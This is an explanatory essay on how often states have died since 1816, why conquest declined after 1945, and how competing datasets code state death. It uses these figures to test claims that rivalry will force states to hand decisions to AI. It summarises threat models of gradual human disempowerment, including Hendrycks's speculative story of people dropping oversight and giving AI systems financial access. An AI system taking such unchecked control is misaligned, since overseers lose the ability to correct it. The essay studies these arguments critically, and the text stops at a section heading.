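# How often states are destroyed, why conquest declined after 1945, and what this implies for rivalry and AI

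## Why does it matter for AI how often states are destroyed?

Political scientists use "state death" to mean the end of a state as an independent country, which Tanisha Fazal (2004) defines as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, Korea died in 1905, when a treaty gave Japan control of its foreign relations, five years before Japan annexed it. Some deaths are voluntary, as when East Germany joined West Germany in 1990. A death is violent when conquest or military occupation causes it. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal pointed out that scholars often assumed survival was a state's first goal but had never systematically examined how often states fail to survive, or why. She found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945.

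Her finding bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Several writers on AI risk argue that rivalry will push countries to hand decisions to machines, whether or not anyone thinks this wise, because a country that declines will lose out to one that doesn't. The strength of this argument depends on what happens to countries that lose out. That depends largely on what strong states do to weak ones, and there are two centuries of evidence about this.

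### How rivalry could force delegation

Delegation to AI means letting AI systems make, or effectively settle, decisions that officials or officers used to make. For example, a system effectively settles which targets to attack if an officer must approve each one it proposes but new proposals arrive every few seconds, leaving no time to check any of them.

The argument that rivalry forces states to delegate goes roughly like this:

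1. AI makes armed forces faster or stronger, and the gain is largest where no human has to approve each step.
2. A state that keeps people in charge gives up part of this gain. It develops a military lag, that is, a shortfall behind its rivals in military technology or organisation.
3. Rivals punish lag. They conquer the lagging state, or its leaders see the danger in time and copy the states ahead of them.
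4. After enough rounds of this, the states that remain are states that delegate, even if every government would have preferred that none did.

The first two steps are claims about technology and war, and they could be false. If AI systems make enough serious mistakes, a force that keeps careful human control may be stronger. Even if both steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without the third, because governments aren't forced to keep up if lagging does them no harm. A government that distrusts AI could accept having the slower army, much as many countries today accept having no aircraft carriers.

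How strongly rivalry pushes a government to delegate decisions to AI depends on the size of the penalty for lagging. As a crude model, let *p* be the added yearly chance that rivals will exploit a state's lag, *L* the loss they would then inflict, and *D* the yearly harm the government expects from handing decisions to AI systems it can't fully trust. Rivalry pushes the government into delegating only if *pL* is greater than *D*. If rivals would destroy the state, *L* is enormous, but *pL* can still be small if *p* is tiny.

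The death rate of states is the most direct measure of this harshest penalty. It is the number of state deaths divided by the number of state-years, where one state existing for one year counts as one state-year. Milder penalties are harder to observe, because a government that gives in to a threat has good reason to hide it, and historians may argue for decades about whether a particular concession was forced. There is less room to dispute whether a state has ceased to exist.

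The overall death rate sets an upper limit on *p*, though the two differ because the overall rate covers both modern and lagging states. If lagging states make up a fraction *f* of all state-years, and the death rate for all states is *d*, then the death rate of lagging states can't exceed *d*/*f*. So where many states lag and hardly any state dies, few can be dying because they lag. They might still lose territory, their governments, or their freedom to say no because they lag, but a death rate doesn't count those losses.

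### Waltz, Wendt and the survival of the unfit

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded the neorealist school, gave this kind of reasoning its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), long before anyone applied it to AI. Neorealists explain the conduct of states by the fact that no government stands above them. Waltz didn't assume that leaders calculate well, and at a 2008 conference in his honour he admitted to disliking the word "rationality", as his fellow realist John Mearsheimer recounts in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). He relied instead on selection, as in a market, where competition closes bakeries that waste flour even if bakers don't understand economics. In his account, states often ignore the balance of power and act foolishly, but those that do "fall by the wayside", and those that follow accepted and successful practices more often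 rise.

Waltz himself noted in the same book that states are destroyed far less often than firms go bankrupt. If almost no states are destroyed, it is unclear what selects among them.

Alexander Wendt (1999) based a reply on this in *Social Theory of International Politics*. Wendt is a constructivist, meaning he gives shared ideas more weight than material power in explaining how states behave. He argues, following the political scientist Timothy McKeown, that natural selection works only if survival is difficult. A change in the environment then soon replaces the badly adapted with the better adapted, whereas the inefficient live on if survival is easy. Wendt calls easy survival "slack". It is the opposite of selection pressure, which is the degree to which competition removes or harms states that lack some trait, such as a modern army.

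Wendt accepts that selection was once powerful. He cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 when Wendt was writing, and he thinks an inability to play power politics had something to do with the losses. But he argues that selection is much weaker among modern states. Very small states like Singapore and Monaco flourish, though they are weaker relative to their neighbours than the Aztecs or Incas were. Germany and Japan nearly destroyed themselves in the Second World War and then recovered. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition from all over the world drove it out, though most of its members had no selfish stake in Kuwait.

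Wendt attributes the survival of weak states to the institution of sovereignty, in which states recognise one another's right to exist and limit their own aggression accordingly. Where that recognition holds, he writes, "survival is not at stake if their relative power falls". This is central to the argument about AI because a state that lags militarily has lost relative power. The conclusion can hold even if his explanation is wrong. Perhaps nuclear weapons or the cost of occupation protect weak states instead. States could still fall behind without being destroyed for as long as the cause of that protection lasted, and Wendt expected it to last.

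The states he describes have mostly stopped destroying each other, but they still fight over borders and care about military power. The slack he found therefore applies only to survival, and a state can suffer a good deal without being destroyed.

Wendt also used Waltz's remark to criticize neorealism. A market works only because some institution stops competitors from murdering each other, so anyone who models world politics on a market, and observes that few states die, has already assumed a fairly tame world. Wendt thought neorealists describe that world in the language of a much more dangerous one. The same criticism may apply to some arguments about AI.

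In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on AI governance, extended the idea of selection from the conduct of states to technology. Historians who study a machine closely usually find that engineers, customers and ministries chose its design and could have built it otherwise. Other scholars find that technology drives social change. Dafoe suggests that both can be right, at different scales of analysis, and he proposes a mechanism for the second view that he calls military-economic adaptationism. A society may choose its tools and institutions freely, but if the choice leaves it poorer or weaker, rivals who chose differently will tend to displace it or force it to change course. On a large enough scale, it then looks as if technology determines how societies develop.

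However, Wendt's evidence suggests that the military part of this filter has let a great deal through in modern times.

### Firms, armies and the AI version

Dan Hendrycks makes the argument about AI in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In a story that he labels speculative, people at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, they drop the checks for efficiency. They also start giving the AI vague instructions instead of detailed ones, and let it access bank accounts and hire and fire people. Hendrycks writes that competition, "be it economic or national", drives these changes, and that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, repeats the claim that there is strong pressure to replace people with AIs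 and reduce oversight.

The formal part of Hendrycks's case rests on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. The population evolving here consists of AI systems, not states. When an army replaces one targeting system with another, the first system loses the contest without any country being harmed. Such selection could be very fast, since developers can copy and modify software in minutes, and a low death rate among states doesn't slow it.

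The sentence about countries being outcompeted is a separate claim, which is true only if something bad happens to those countries. But Hendrycks says unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle on which selection depends.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control, with no AI takeover or sudden leap in capability. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. That dependence weakens as AI becomes more competitive than people in these roles. Decision-makers at all levels come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

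"Displaced" can mean several things. Kulveit and colleagues explain the mechanism most concretely for firms. AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, and a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind and may become unable to compete at all. This is plausible because firms do fail. Ministers can lose office too. But a state that keeps strict human oversight of its army doesn't go bankrupt in the same way, so Waltz's remark is a serious difficulty for extending the argument to states. Applying it to countries without adjustment wrongly assumes that they die as often as companies do.

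The death rate of states bears only on the pressure that comes from other states, so this objection applies to only part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, even if it has no foreign enemies. Competition between companies inside a country could also spread AI through its economy, and the companies could then lobby the state to accept this.

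*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if progress does continue uninterrupted, the fact that a state is behind doesn't by itself show that it must follow.

### Removal and the fear of removal

The third step of the argument joins two different processes with "or". One is selection, in which rivals remove the states that lag. The other is anticipation, in which leaders act because they fear removal, even if no state is removed.

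An equation that Hendrycks cites helps to keep them apart. The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes in a population, and nothing in it refers to genes, so it can describe states as well. Let *z* be the share of military decisions that a state delegates to AI. Let *w* be 1 if the state survives a given period and 0 if it dies, and let Δ*z* be the change in *z* within a surviving state. Leaving newly founded states aside,

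(average *w*) × (change in average *z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the part due to selection, and it is positive if the states that delegate more are also the ones that survive. The last term is the part due to states changing themselves, for any reason. If no state dies, *w* is 1 for every state, so the covariance is zero and selection contributes nothing, however far behind some states are. Any movement towards delegation then has to come from governments that change their own practice.

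Even if rivals destroyed states fairly often, the share of states that delegate to AI would rise slowly as a result. In an invented example, half of 200 states delegate fully and half not at all, and each year rivals destroy 1 percent of the remaining holdouts and none of the others. After fifty years about 60 holdouts are left, and the share of states that delegate has risen from 50 percent to about 62 percent. The shift might be faster if measured by population or territory, because conquerors grow. AI changes a great deal in a single year, so if rivalry is to force delegation soon, states will have to delegate mainly because they anticipate being destroyed if they don't.

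Wendt noted the same difference in speed. He argues that selection takes many generations, while imitation can spread through a population in one, and that states "not yet in danger of extinction" may copy the tough behaviour of others after seeing what happened to trusting states. There is some statistical support for the idea that states adopt technology in anticipation of danger. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and they find that adoption is faster when power is spread more widely among states and competition between them is stronger. But attack and coercion are different dangers, and a leader who modernises for fear of coercion would keep doing so even if conquest became impossible.

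Anticipation is also less discriminating than selection, because leaders adopt whatever they believe will keep their states alive, whether or not it does. If handing decisions to AI made armies worse, selection would work against it, but frightened governments watching one another might still do it for years. States also sometimes copy one another for reasons that have little to do with fear. Wendt cites research by the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues, who found that states grew rapidly more alike in the late twentieth century without any material incentive linked to survival. A general staff might similarly buy an AI command system because it thinks a serious general staff should have one.

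A low death rate among states is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that states can safely fall behind their rivals, or that leaders fear falling behind so much that few states ever fall far enough to tempt a conqueror. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at what happened to states that did fall far behind, and by checking whether governments with little reason to fear conquest let their armies decline.

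## How do researchers decide what is a state and when it has died?

The lists that political scientists use to calculate state death rates have different dates for Korea's death. Some use 1905, but one uses 1910, when Japan annexed it. Whoever compiles such a list has to decide which political bodies were states and which events end a state. The first decision matters more, since the longest list in common use has about twice as many entries as the others.

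### Getting onto a list

The oldest of these lists comes from the Correlates of War Project, an American research effort that began in the 1960s. For the years before 1920, its *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) requires a state to have more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, headed by at least a chargé d'affaires (a diplomat ranking below an ambassador). After 1920, a state must either belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or have more than 500,000 people and receive missions from two major powers.

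Melvin Small and David Singer, who explained these rules in 1982, wanted each state to be "a player more than a pawn". They chose Britain and France because most governments before the First World War followed their lead in recognising new countries. They sometimes overrode their own rules. They left out wartime Slovakia, which more than 25 states recognised, because it had signed its foreign policy over to Germany. They included Nepal, which no major power had recognised, because almost every observer considered it independent.

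A test based on European diplomacy partly measures contact with Europe. Argentina declared independence in 1816 but enters the Correlates of War list only in 1841. The Ashanti Empire, in what is now Ghana, never enters it, though it had about 3 million people at its peak and fought Britain repeatedly over about seventy years (Noonan and Teorell 2023, *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0*). About 96 nineteenth-century states are missing from most analyses because they had too little contact with Europe. These omissions also distort the history of war. The Correlates of War list records no interstate war between 1836 and 1845. Noonan and Teorell, using a wider list of states, find more interstate wars in those years than in all but two of the other decades up to 1945.

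Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward published a rival list in 1999 that doesn't require British and French diplomatic missions. They count a country as independent if it has a fairly autonomous administration over some territory, if local actors or the state it depends on consider it a distinct entity, and if it has more than 250,000 people. They list smaller countries, such as Monaco, separately. Their list includes Afghanistan from 1816, while the Correlates of War list includes it only from 1919. It still omits Ashanti and many other states that Europeans later colonised.

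Griffiths and Butcher searched for these states and found 100 completely new cases, which brought their total to 363 (*Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, 2013). The second version cut the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000, and the total rose to 482 (Butcher and Griffiths, *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, 2020). A state on their list must also be autonomous, and its sovereignty must be either uncontested or acknowledged by "the relevant international actors". In the early nineteenth century these could be its neighbours, because Griffiths and Butcher treat the world of that time as several loosely connected systems, which had merged into one by 1920. Ashanti therefore counts as a state until its death in 1896.

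Judging early states this way has some theoretical support. *The state made the system and the system made the state* (2026) argues that where states have little capacity to interact, statehood depends more on a state's own declaration and less on recognition by others. For example, a West African king in 1820 had little reason to want France to recognize his state by sending a chargé d'affaires.

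The totals aren't strictly comparable. The political scientist Steven Miller distributes a copy of the Correlates of War list with 243 entries, and his *Gleditsch-Ward (Independent States) System Membership Data (1816-2017)* has 216. A state that dies and comes back gets a second entry, so both files have more entries than countries. The second version of the ISD also repeats states, and lists the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar three times.

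Fazal amended the Correlates of War list. As she explains in *State Membership in the International System*, she searched British and French archives for treaties with polities that the project had overlooked, and checked that each polity met the project's population threshold. This added a number of states and gave many others an earlier starting date. Her list still depends on contact with Europe, but a treaty is an easier requirement to meet than a pair of permanent missions.

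### What ends a state

Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. A state is dead by this definition if a foreign government formally conducts its diplomacy, even if its king stays on the throne and still collects taxes. A state that signs its own treaties is alive, even if its government does whatever a neighbour wants. Hungary survived 1956 by this standard, although Soviet troops removed its government. Requiring a formal loss helps researchers date a state's death, because they can usually find a treaty or proclamation that records it. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) uses the same definition.

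Fazal calls any state death by conquest or occupation violent. Butcher and Griffiths record how a state ended (colonisation, conquest or annexation, voluntary unification, dissolution, partition by outside powers, or something else) and, separately, whether it ended violently, meaning that someone was killed. A state that surrenders to an invading army before anyone is killed therefore dies violently for Fazal but not for Butcher and Griffiths. They researched these details only up to 1920, and mainly for states missing from the Correlates of War list. The Correlates of War and Gleditsch-Ward lists give dates but no causes, so anyone using them to count conquests has to look up how each state ended.

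Wartime occupations are the hardest cases to classify. The Correlates of War Project keeps an overrun state on its list as long as its government can maintain an independent force of at least 100,000 in active combat. Belgium and Serbia met this condition in the First World War, but the Netherlands and Poland did not in the Second. Gleditsch and Ward instead keep a state on their list if it regains its sovereignty within ten years. The Netherlands therefore drops off the Correlates of War list in 1940 but stays on Gleditsch and Ward's. By Fazal's definition, an occupied country can die and later come back to life.

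### Six endings under rival rules

The table below applies these rules to six cases. The last column applies Fazal's definition to the facts of each case, so it may differ from her own coding.

| Case | Correlates of War | Gleditsch and Ward | ISD, version 2 | Fazal's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, 1849 (British annexation) | Nothing; never on the list | Nothing; never on the list | Death, probably dated before 1848 | Violent death, if Punjab was a state |
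| Baltic states, 1940 (Soviet annexation) | Exit; return in 1991 | Exit; return in 1991 | Exit; return in 1991 | Violent death by occupation |
| Germany, 1945 (Allied occupation) | Exit; return in 1990 | Exit; West Germany enters in 1949 | Exit, by its sovereignty rule | Violent death by occupation |
| South Vietnam, 1975 (North Vietnamese conquest) | Exit | Exit | Exit | Violent death by conquest |
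| East Germany, 1990 (union with West Germany) | Exit; West Germany exits too | Exit; West Germany continues | Exit | Voluntary death |
| Iraq, 2003 (US-led occupation) | Nothing | Nothing | No final exit | Arguably a temporary death by occupation |

Punjab was a large kingdom that fought two wars against Britain, but two of the three lists omit it. Whether a list counts Punjab as a state also affects how its wars are classified. The war of 1845–46 is a colonial war in the Correlates of War data and an internal one in Gleditsch (2004), *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*. Noonan and Teorell, who take their states from the ISD, classify it as a war between two states. They don't do the same for the second war, of 1848–49, which suggests that the ISD ends Punjab after the first, when Britain placed a resident in Lahore to supervise its government. It is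 also unclear whether Punjab's death counts as "colonisation", because the ISD reserves that term for imperial expansion into non-adjacent land, and Punjab was thousands of miles from Britain but bordered British India.

The Soviet Union took over the Baltic states with very little fighting. Soviet troops moved in under an ultimatum, and parliaments newly elected without any real opposition then asked to join the Soviet Union. These requests make the takeover look a bit like a voluntary union. Fazal's category of occupation is useful here because it classifies the deaths of these states by the presence of a foreign army rather than by the formal requests to join.

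Germany leaves the Gleditsch-Ward list on 7 May 1945, and West Germany enters in September 1949, according to package documentation on MyNixOS, a software catalogue. The ten-year rule might have counted Germany as surviving, but two new states had replaced it. West Germany doesn't appear on the Correlates of War list until May 1955. Beger (2023) shows in *G&W and COW country code differences* that the lists also disagree about reunification. Gleditsch and Ward treat the united country as a continuation of West Germany, while the Correlates of War Project returns to the code it had used for Germany before its division.

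The way a dataset records mergers can double its count of state deaths. The Correlates of War Project lists both Yemeni states as ending on 21 May 1990 and both German states as ending on 2 October 1990. Counting these exits gives four deaths from two voluntary mergers, whereas Gleditsch and Ward's list gives two.

South Vietnam is the easiest case, and the lists agree on it. Someone reading Fazal's definition very literally could still dispute the date, because the South formally remained a separate country under a communist government until July 1976.

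Iraq is the hardest case. An American-led authority governed the country for over a year, so Iraq did not control its own foreign policy during that time, as the occupying powers openly acknowledged. But the Correlates of War Project listed every state that existed in 2002, including Iraq, as existing without a break through the end of 2004. Under the ten-year rule, Iraq couldn't have counted as a state death anyway. Many scholars would call this a foreign-imposed regime change, in which another state removes a country's leader and political system but leaves the country in existence.

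### States that nobody recognises

*How States Die* (Lemke 2025) does count Iraq, and would probably count the other five. It holds that a state exists wherever a state-like body controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise it. This includes what Lemke calls territorial contenders. *Territorial Contenders* (Lemke and Crabtree 2019) describes these as organisations that govern people in an area they exclusively control, and that usually have soldiers and raise revenue, but lack universal diplomatic recognition. The Islamic State was one while it held territory in Iraq and Syria. Somaliland, which has run its own affairs since 1991, is another.

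Lemke and Crabtree identified 187 contenders within the borders of 62 states. They write that contenders outnumber sovereign states by three to one, but this ratio seems to compare all the contenders in their data with only those 62 states. The average number per state was 0.44. The average contender had about 1.5 million residents, more than some members of the United Nations, and access to about 9,000 troops. Contenders tend not to last. The data contain 1,942 yearly observations, an average of a little over ten years per contender, and many contenders ended when the recognised government defeated them.

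Lemke also counts more kinds of state death. He dates Somalia's death to 1991, when its government collapsed and no other state took over. Gleditsch, reviewing the book, notes that Lemke includes cases where a territorial contender, a group that already holds territory, replaces a government. By that rule Afghanistan would seem to have died in 2021, when the Taliban, who already held much of the countryside, took Kabul. Gleditsch thinks this rule may be reasonable but asks why it should matter whether the new rulers held territory beforehand. It isn't obvious why overthrowing a government should count as state death when rebels from the countryside do it but not when revolutionaries from the capital do.

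Lemke's definition is too wide for studying what rivals do to a state that falls behind, because it includes governments that lose to their own rebels. Such a government may have had a weak army, but no foreign rival has punished it. Fazal's violent deaths are a closer measure of that punishment. Lemke's data are more useful for comparing political bodies that have diplomatic recognition with similar ones that have to survive without it.

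### Which way the choices push the death rate

Adding small and non-European states raises the death rate before 1945 and hardly changes it afterwards. All 120 entries that Butcher and Griffiths added in their second version had ended by 1945, the last being the Sultanate of Aussa, in present-day Ethiopia, in 1944. Small countries that survived into the age of the United Nations were mostly on the lists already, so a search for missing states mainly finds states that died earlier.

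The wider list may even slightly overstate the rate of state death before 1945. Noonan and Teorell point out that the ISD counts Monaco, San Marino and Andorra as states only from the early 1990s, when they joined the United Nations, though Gleditsch and Ward's supplementary list includes all three from 1816. Leaving them out removes about 390 state-years from the denominator before 1945, which makes little difference in a list of hundreds of states.

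Some of the added deaths were not conquests, either. Nine of the 120 are dated 18 August 1866, when a group of small German states joined Prussia in the alliance that became the North German Confederation. Four Maori polities are listed as ending on 28 October 1835, when northern chiefs declared New Zealand an independent country. Anyone using this list's total death rate to estimate how often states were conquered should first remove cases like these.

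The Correlates of War rules exclude many of the states that Europeans were about to colonise, which makes the nineteenth century look safer than it was. After 1920, the rules admit members of the League or the United Nations of any size. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, entered the list in 2000 but would have been too small to qualify in 1850. Tiny countries that nobody is trying to conquer add safe state-years to the later period and bring its death rate down slightly. Fazal's amendments restore some of the missing nineteenth-century states.

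How a list treats occupations mostly affects its count of state deaths before 1945. The ten-year rule excludes a cluster of violent deaths just before the decline that scholars want to explain, namely Germany's conquests of 1940, including Norway and the Netherlands. After 1945 it excludes Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in August 1990 and lost about seven months later. Because the rule removes more violent deaths from the earlier period than from the later one, it makes the fall in the number of conquests look smaller than it would if every occupation counted.

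A definition based on formal control may understate how much strong states have dominated their neighbours since 1945, if they have become more willing to do so without taking over a neighbour's diplomacy. Lemke's wider definition helps correct for this by counting deaths that Fazal would leave out, although Gleditsch reports that contenders also appear to have died less often since 1945.

Violent state deaths since 1945 are so rare that one disputed case noticeably changes the rate. If a researcher counts three, adding Iraq raises the rate by a third. The rate would still be very low, because by the end of the twentieth century each year added nearly 200 state-years to the denominator, one for each state.

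## How often have states died since 1816, and what changed in 1945?

Fazal notes in *State Death* (2007) that about half of the states on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. According to a set of study notes on her 2004 article, she counted 50 state deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 1992, and 35 were violent.

Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), written for general readers after Russia invaded Ukraine, reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, although the world then had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in those years. About half of all the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

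These figures don't quite match the article's, since 35 out of 202 is only 17 percent. The likely reason is that the article used the original Correlates of War list, and Europeans conquered many of the states that Fazal later added to it.

### What the survival analysis found

The raw count of deaths can't show whether states became safer after 1945, because the number of states roughly tripled and the new ones differed from the old. Fazal dealt with this by using event history analysis, a method that medical researchers also use to compare how long patients survive. Its basic quantity is the hazard, which is the chance that a state dies in a given year if it has survived until then. The version she used, the Cox model, looks like this:

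*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard for a state that has existed for *t* years, and each *x* is a trait, such as having an ally. One of the traits is whether the year falls after 1945. The model compares each state that died with the states that survived to the same age, so it can compare a thirty-year-old state in 1870 with one in 1980. States that still existed when the data end are counted as having survived at least until then. Leaving them out would greatly overstate how often states died, because most states never have.

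For the years after 1945, exp(*β*) was about 0.06 for violent deaths. A state's yearly risk of violent death was therefore about one-seventeenth of that of an earlier state with the same power, alliances and position relative to rivals. Fazal got similar results when she left out the state deaths of the Second World War, and again when she added the Soviet satellites. The model can't explain the drop, because the variable for "after 1945" picks up everything that changed at about that time, from nuclear weapons to the United Nations.

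### The death rate worked by hand

A hazard ratio compares two periods without giving the risk in either. For that we need deaths and state-years.

The Correlates of War list had 23 states in 1816 and about 65 in 1945. It averaged about 42 states over those 130 years, or roughly 5,500 state-years. From 1946 to 2025 it averaged about 150 states, or about 12,000 state-years over 80 years.

Fazal's list of 50 state deaths runs to 1992, so we have to subtract those after 1945. The violent ones were probably South Vietnam and Kuwait. Seven others were voluntary: Syria, which joined Egypt in 1958; Zanzibar, which joined Tanganyika in 1964; both Germanies and both Yemens in 1990; and Czechoslovakia in 1992. That leaves about 33 violent and 8 voluntary deaths before 1946. If *r* is the yearly death rate, a state's chance of dying within 50 years is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵⁰.

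| Deaths counted | Number | State-years | Yearly rate | Chance within 50 years | 95% range for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, 1816–1945 | 33 | 5,500 | 0.60% | 26% | 19–34% |
| Voluntary, 1816–1945 | 8 | 5,500 | 0.15% | 7% | 3–13% |
| Violent, 1946–2025 (South Vietnam, Kuwait) | 2 | 12,000 | 0.017% | 0.8% | 0.1–3% |
| Violent, 1946–2025 (adding Afghanistan, Iraq) | 4 | 12,000 | 0.033% | 1.7% | 0.5–4% |
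| Voluntary, 1946–2025 | 7 | 12,000 | 0.058% | 2.9% | 1–6% |

The table has two rows for violent deaths after 1945, one with the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq and one without. Fazal wrote in 2022 that these occupations qualify as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted neither country's territory. Including them doubles the post-1945 rate, but a state's chance of dying violently within 50 years still falls from about one in four before 1945 to about one in sixty afterward.

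The ranges matter most when the counts are tiny. With two deaths, the top of the range is the rate at which we would see two or fewer deaths only 2.5 percent of the time, and the bottom is the rate at which we would see two or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The top is about thirty times the bottom, so we know the modern rate of violent death only very roughly. But even the highest plausible rate is far below the lowest plausible rate for the earlier period.

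The split between periods is a reconstruction and could be off by a few deaths. If the later period ends in 1992, as Fazal's list of deaths does, it has two violent deaths in about 5,900 state-years. That is 6 percent of the earlier rate, which agrees with her hazard ratio. Her 2022 summary, which uses a different list, allows a second check. One death every three years makes about 43 in 130 years. With a third as many states as today's 195, or 65, there were about 8,450 state-years, so the yearly rate was about 0.5 percent.

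The overall death rate *d* puts an upper limit on the risk to states that lag militarily, which is useful for the argument about rivalry and AI. If half of all states lag and every violent death since 1945 happened because the state lagged, the yearly risk to lagging states has been about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,500, counting four deaths. This is an average over 80 years and many kinds of state, and Taiwan's risk is presumably much higher than Portugal's.

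### Deaths came in waves

States died at an average rate of 0.6 percent a year before 1946, but most of the deaths came in two short periods. Of the roughly forty states that left the Correlates of War list before 1946, about thirty did so in these two periods, which total twenty years. Between 1860 and 1871, thirteen Italian and German states left the list as Italy and Germany unified. The Correlates of War Project dates the end of Baden and Württemberg to 18 January 1871, the day the German princes proclaimed their empire at Versailles. Between 1938 and 1945, seventeen more states left the list, starting with Austria and ending with Germany and Japan. The First World War removed few states, partly because Belgium and Serbia stayed on the list while occupied.

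Colonial expansion is a major cause of state death on a wider list, though it looks like a minor one on this list, where the main cases are Tunisia, Egypt, Korea, Morocco and Ethiopia, spread over more than fifty years. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, Griffiths and Butcher count 134 states in 1816, more than in any later year of the century. The number fell steeply in the middle of the century, through conquest, unification and states joining larger ones, and reached its lowest point in 1912. A review of their later book, *Before Colonization*, in the Asian Review of Books names colonialism as a key driver of the decline. Some of the states on Griffiths and Butcher's list lasted only a few decades. Dagestan, for example, existed from 1834 until Russia conquered it in 1859. Not every state that died outside Europe fell to Europeans. Herat, which lasted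 from 1829 to 1863, fell to an Afghan ruler.

Fazal describes a hierarchy of recognition behind the colonial state deaths. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian rulers took these as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three.

The waves also affect how we should read Fazal's finding that half of the violently killed states came back. Eleven of the seventeen states that left the list between 1938 and 1945 had returned by the end of 1945, but none of the thirteen Italian and German states ever did. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of restoration, but the occupied countries of the 1940s also needed the Allies to defeat Germany. Korea had to wait forty years for Japan's defeat, and the Baltic states waited about fifty for the Soviet Union to break up.

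So states that died violently were often restored later, and the consequences of losing were somewhat milder than the death rate alone suggests. This probably wouldn't have reassured a government deciding in 1935 whether to modernise its army. Its ministers couldn't have known who would win the next war, and most of them wouldn't have lived to see their state restored fifty years later.

### Four attempts to absorb a whole state

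Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, compiled new data on attempts to take territory by force. Attempts to take part of a state remained common after 1945, but attempts to take an entire state did not. The clearest attempts to take an entire state between 1945 and 2022 were against South Korea in 1950, South Vietnam and Timor-Leste in 1975, and Kuwait in 1990.

No count of state deaths includes South Korea, although it came very close to dying in 1950. North Korea invaded in June and took Seoul within three days. By August its army had pushed the defenders into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. An American-led United Nations force then landed behind the North Korean lines and reversed the invasion. China entered the war on North Korea's side, and the armistice of 1953 left the border close to where it had started.

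South Vietnam is the only one of the four that never came back. Its army collapsed within about two months of the North's offensive in the spring of 1975, two years after American troops had left. The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, lists Vietnam among "(re)unifications", along with Germany and Yemen. The label is reasonable for the outcome, but it doesn't distinguish between very different causes.

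The independence movement in Timor-Leste, a former Portuguese colony, declared a state on 28 November 1975. Indonesia invaded nine days later, annexed the territory in 1976, and held it until 1999, when the Timorese voted for independence. Because hardly any countries had recognised the new state in 1975, the Correlates of War list includes it only from 2002, and Indonesia's conquest doesn't count as a state death.

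In August 1990, Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days, then declared it an Iraqi province. A coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February.

The attackers mostly chose states whose right to exist was already in dispute. Of the four targets, only Kuwait was a member of the United Nations when it was attacked. The two Korean governments each claimed the whole peninsula, both Vietnamese governments had at some point claimed to represent the whole country, and Timor-Leste was barely a week old.

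Tibet could also count as a state death. It had governed itself for almost four decades before Chinese troops entered in 1950, but the standard lists leave it out because it lacked general recognition. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, counts it alongside South Vietnam as an entire nation whose conquest other countries widely accepted. Adding Tibet and Timor-Leste to the four violent deaths would make six in 80 years, still a very low rate. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have been another attempt to conquer a whole state.

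### The voluntary deaths of 1990 to 1993

More states disappeared in the three years around the end of the Cold War than conquerors have eliminated since 1945. North and South Yemen merged in May 1990. East Germany joined West Germany that October, a few months after parties that wanted unification won a large majority in its first free election. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, while Yugoslavia was breaking up in a series of wars. Czechoslovakia split peacefully into two countries on 1 January 1993.

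The Correlates of War Project doesn't count the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia as a state death, because it treats Russia and Serbia as the same states under new names. Counting both as voluntary deaths would raise the voluntary rate since 1945 from 0.058 to 0.075 percent a year. "Voluntary" doesn't describe Yugoslavia's breakup well, but no foreign state conquered the country.

Military weakness explains very little of this. The Soviet Union had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals when it ceased to exist, and East Germany had a modern army and a large Soviet garrison. Rivalry may have contributed to the Soviet collapse if the arms race wore out the economy by making the country spend too much on keeping up. In 1985, a government worried about its survival might have learned more by listening to its own citizens than by comparing its military strength with its rivals'.

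Yemen's union in 1990 was voluntary, but when southern leaders tried to leave in 1994, the northern army defeated them within about two months. The state they declared during the war had won almost no recognition, so the lists show only the peaceful merger of 1990.

### Lemke's challenge

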